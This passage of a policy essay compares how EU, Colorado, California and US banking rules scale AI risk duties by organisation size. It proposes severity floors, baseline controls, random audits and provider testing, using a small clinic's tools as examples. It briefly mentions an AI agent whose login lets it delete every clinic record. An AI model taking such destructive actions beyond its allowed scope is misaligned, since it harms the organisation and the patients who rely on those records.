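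Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists healthcare and education among the public services. A private clinic could therefore have to assess a CV screener that handles 150 applicants a year, while a recruitment agency that filters 100,000 would not. The duty doesn't depend on the organisation's size or the number of people exposed. The assessment requires a deployer to write down who could be harmed and what it will do if they are. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessment, and requires the EU's AI Office to write a questionnaire to simplify the work.

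The duty to support staff's understanding of AI already applies, but the rules for high-risk systems don't start until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as CV screeners, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Many existing tools may be exempt for longer, because the rules cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that has lawfully sold one copy by then can go on selling the same design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A clinic that buys a CV screener in 2027 might therefore use it for years without the rules applying. It could also have trouble finding out when an update had brought the tool under the rules, because vendors disclose little about updates.

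Colorado tried proportionality by size more openly. Its 2024 AI law would have exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees, under certain conditions, from running a risk management programme and completing impact assessments. Our clinic, with 45 staff, would have qualified. But before the exemption came into use, the state replaced the whole law in May 2026 with the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops risk management programmes and impact assessments for everyone. Instead, deployers must tell people when a tool materially influences an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them. They must also explain bad outcomes and offer a human review where commercially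 reasonable.

Commentators disagree about whether any size exemption survives. LawFuel reports one for organisations with 40 or fewer employees but advises readers to check the final text. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) writes in *A view from DC* that the law applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. His article is from November 2026 and compares the rules in detail, so it is probably the better guide. The exemption matters less now because Colorado has removed the most expensive duties for large deployers too.

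The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may be slow. Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged the 2024 law in court, and the judge ordered the attorney general not to enforce it, or its replacement, until two weeks after a ruling on x.AI's request for an injunction. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a US Chamber of Commerce submission, the attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

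According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, cover only businesses that have revenue above roughly $28 million, handle the personal information of 100,000 or more people or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Small businesses that meet none of these criteria are exempt.

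American bank regulators leave more to judgement. Their 2011 guidance called for banks to validate the models they used for lending and other decisions, to a degree that suited their risks and the extent of their modelling. In October 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told community banks that the guidance didn't require validation every year. It said examiners wouldn't criticise a bank solely for the frequency or scope of its validation if the bank had reasonably based them on its own risks. The OCC counts banks with up to $30 billion in assets as community banks, so they can be far larger than any clinic. The approach is sensible for a bank with two simple models, but it depends on the bank's own view of its risks, which is where critics of scaling by risk expect errors.

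| Rule | What triggers the duty | What small size changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties on deployers | A high-risk kind of use | Lower maximum fines |
| EU rights assessment | A high-risk use by a public body, a private provider of public services, or certain lenders and insurers | Nothing |
| EU duties on providers | A high-risk kind of use | Shorter documents and simpler quality management |
| Colorado's 2024 law, never applied | A high-risk kind of use | No risk programme or impact assessment below 50 employees, under conditions |
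| Colorado's 2026 law | A tool that materially influences an important decision | Nothing, by Zweifel-Keegan's account |
| California's rules | A tool that replaces human judgement in an important decision | No duties below three thresholds |
| OCC guidance of 2025 | Use of models by a community bank | The bank chooses how often and how deeply to validate |

### Fewer people at each small organisation

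The usual defence of lighter duties for small organisations is that their mistakes reach fewer people. This is true of each organisation individually. If the message sorter misses 1 in 100 urgent messages, a practice that receives five a year will miss one about every 20 years, while a group that receives 600 will miss six a year. An inspector who could visit only one of them should visit the group.

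The defence fails across the whole sector. A thousand clinics like ours receive 60,000 urgent messages a year, as many as a hundred groups with 450 staff each, and an exemption for small organisations would leave them all uncovered. The defence also means little to a patient, whose chance of being missed depends on the sorter, not the clinic's size. Having fewer people at each site is a good reason for each clinic to do less if somebody else does the rest.

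### Duties that fall on providers

Defenders of the EU's approach can answer that the provider examines rare, severe failures, testing the system once for everyone and spreading the minimum cost across all its customers. In principle this is the best reply to the argument about size, because defenders can accept that testing has a fixed cost and assign it to the party that can best afford it.

The reply is weaker in practice. The provider duties won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the exception for existing designs delays them further. The European law also eases duties for small organisations mainly when they are providers, so the clinic and the small vendor it relies on may both do lighter work.

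Europe has also taken AI in machinery out of the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, through the Omnibus. Ståhl and Romani (2026), both European trade union officials, object to this in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, giving the example of a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery. The Act's own rules for AI in regulated products don't start until then either, so if the Commission meets its deadline, workers lose a year compared with the original timetable. Ståhl and Romani overstate the delay when they call it a two-year limbo. The more serious worry is that the replacement rules could be weaker, which nobody can judge until they exist.

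Colorado's law requires developers to tell deployers about known limitations and about material updates that may affect performance, which is the notice the clinic wanted in its contract. But Davis Wright Tremaine reports that the law largely exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and the businesses that handle data for them. A typical clinic and the vendor of its message sorter would both be exempt.

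Even a perfect provider can't test everything. It doesn't know that the clinic leaves its routine pile unopened from Friday to Monday, and that delay may determine whether a missed heart attack kills the patient.

### Categories based on severity

A law can avoid the problem of likelihood by listing dangerous uses, as the EU does. The EU's list catches some rare harms that a deployer's own risk score would miss. The Omnibus also contains a test based only on severity. Under it, AI used only for convenience or efficiency in a product doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety, however unlikely that failure is.

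That test applies only to products that already fall under certain EU safety laws and need an outside assessment. Other uses have to be on the list, and the results for the clinic's tools are uneven. The CV screener is on it. The list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, which might or might not cover software that sorts a clinic's messages. Much depends on the purpose the vendor states, so a product described as an inbox organiser is less likely to be covered than one described as detecting emergencies. The agent isn't on the list, although it could destroy every record the clinic holds.

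Colorado's categories would miss the agent too. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* reports that the new law excludes low-stakes or routine processes, including routine scheduling and administrative routing. Moving an appointment is a low-stakes decision, but the danger comes from what else the agent's login allows, and the categories are based on decisions rather than permissions.

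Severity-based categories remove the need to guess a probability, but they cover only the harms that legislators thought of. A clinic that asks its staff to name the worst credible outcome will identify more.

### What equal duties cost

Businesses make the opposite complaint, that strict duties cost small firms too much. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the technology trade association ACT, reports that its members found the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal scholar's critique, argues that the AI Act over-regulates and that the Omnibus mostly delayed the problem without fixing it. The Omnibus acknowledges that delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected.

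None of these sources gives a cost figure for a small deployer. Crenshaw complains that Colorado's officials published no quantitative estimate of what their rules would cost, but the Chamber's submission doesn't supply one either. The best-known numbers come from privacy law. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel estimated in 2022 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to leave it, and halved the number of new ones. This is good evidence that a general rule can drive out small suppliers, but weaker evidence about deployers, who mostly buy software rather than sell it.

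A deployer may lose little by giving up a use of AI, as the clinic found with its CV screener. If a rule leads other small employers to drop their CV screeners too, some applicants will be better off. But a rule that made the clinic abandon its message sorter would take 500 more hours of nurses' time and might make care worse.

There is better evidence for the danger that a duty produces paperwork without checks. The allegations against Delve suggest that companies can buy ready-made policies and board minutes, and many charities have policies without any sign that they carry out checks. A duty to hold a document costs a small organisation nearly as much as a large one and may not make anyone check any outputs. This is an argument about what the duty should require. A four-person practice required to send its sorter 20 invented emergencies would spend less than two hours on the test and learn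 more than it would from writing a risk management policy, which would take longer and teach it very little.

### Four remedies

A **severity floor** guarantees some minimum of attention to any use that could kill someone, cause irreversible injury or close the organisation, however unlikely that is. The clinic's 40-hour reserve is a version of this. A floor answers the argument about risk, because a clean record can no longer reduce the hours to zero, but it doesn't answer the argument about size. If the floor is five hours for each such use, the clinic spends 20 of its 100 hours on the sorter, scribe, agent and chatbot. A four-person practice with the same tools would also need 20 hours, but has only nine. The floor works better as a requirement to test, limit or stop each use, since it takes minutes to announce a rule that staff never look up doses in a chatbot.

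Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, launched in 2014, sets the same five baseline cyber security controls for organisations of every size: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts, and protection against malware. Researchers at Lancaster University examined whether these controls would protect small firms' networks from attacks over the internet that exploited 200 known weaknesses. The controls dealt with nearly all of the weaknesses, at least in part. The government also cites insurance data in which organisations with the controls made 92% fewer claims.

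The insurance figure probably overstates the scheme's effect, because firms that seek a certificate are likely to be more careful anyway. The Lancaster study avoids that problem but assumes that firms apply the controls properly. The scheme's larger weakness is low take-up. Government surveys have found that only about 3% of businesses hold the certificate, although some public contracts require it.

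The scheme works as well as it does because attackers use the same few weaknesses against everybody. Destructive AI agents are similar because what they can destroy depends on their permissions, and the same limits on deletion protect a clinic, a school or a car rental firm. Missed emergencies are different because no setting makes a sorter recognise a badly described stroke. A baseline for sorters would have to be a fallback, such as a person opening the whole routine pile every day. Baselines are also easiest for the smallest organisations to adopt when the vendor turns them on by default, as PocketOS's hosting company now does by delaying every deletion.

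In a random audit, someone picks some of the uses rated low-risk by lot and examines them thoroughly. This can find uses that were put in the wrong category, which are probably common, but it can't find a failure that happens once in 1,000 years. Suppose 1,000 clinics each rate two uses as low-risk, and an auditor spends three hours on each of 100 uses drawn from the 2,000. That takes 300 hours, or 18 minutes per clinic. If 1 use in 20 has the wrong rating, the auditor should find about five, and the chance of finding none is under 1%.

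There is decent evidence that random inspection changes behaviour. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that injuries fell by 9.4% at California workplaces that the state's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection, compared with similar workplaces it hadn't inspected. They found no detectable effect on jobs, sales or survival, which is some evidence against the fear that enforcement drives firms out of business. The result doesn't transfer neatly to rare AI failures, because the workplaces were in dangerous industries and the injuries were common enough to count.

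For AI, the difficulty is getting the authority to inspect. A network of clinics can ask its members to allow inspections but can't require them to. The EU has part of what an auditor would need, because a provider that decides its system isn't high-risk, despite being in a listed area, must register the system and document its reasons. The Omnibus simplified the registration but kept that duty, and national authorities can ask for the reasons. They could check 100 randomly chosen entries from the register each year to estimate how often providers wrongly classify their own systems as not high-risk.

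Of the remedies, stronger duties on providers deal best with the fixed amount of work that testing takes. A vendor with 1,000 clinics could write 1,500 varied emergencies in 125 hours and, if the sorter caught them all, show a miss rate below 0.2%. That is seven and a half minutes per clinic, compared with 125,000 hours in total if every clinic did the same work itself. The vendor could also repeat the test at every update, which clinics can't do reliably because they don't know when updates happen. Nurses who don't work for the vendor should write some of the messages, or the vendor may end up testing only what its sorter already does well.

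| Remedy | Hours for a four-person practice | What it deals with best | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity floor | Up to 20 if it must test all four uses, far fewer if it may limit or stop them | Clean records that make a dangerous use look safe | Practices without the hours |
| Baseline controls | About 6, or almost none if the vendor supplies them | Agents and leaked data | Wrong answers, such as missed emergencies |
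| Random audits | 18 minutes on average | Uses in the wrong category | Failures too rare for any sample |
| Provider duties | A few minutes | The fixed cost of testing | Faults in how the practice uses the tool |

For the smallest deployers, provider duties and baseline controls that are on by default should come first, because they are the only remedies here whose cost per organisation falls as more organisations share them. A severity floor can then be narrow. The vendor tests whether the sorter recognises emergencies, and the practice spends its hour checking how long a message can sit in the routine pile before a person opens it, which the vendor can't see. Random audits come last because they require someone with the money to pay an auditor and the right to inspect. Until a regulator or a clinic network has both, a low rating will usually go unquestioned.
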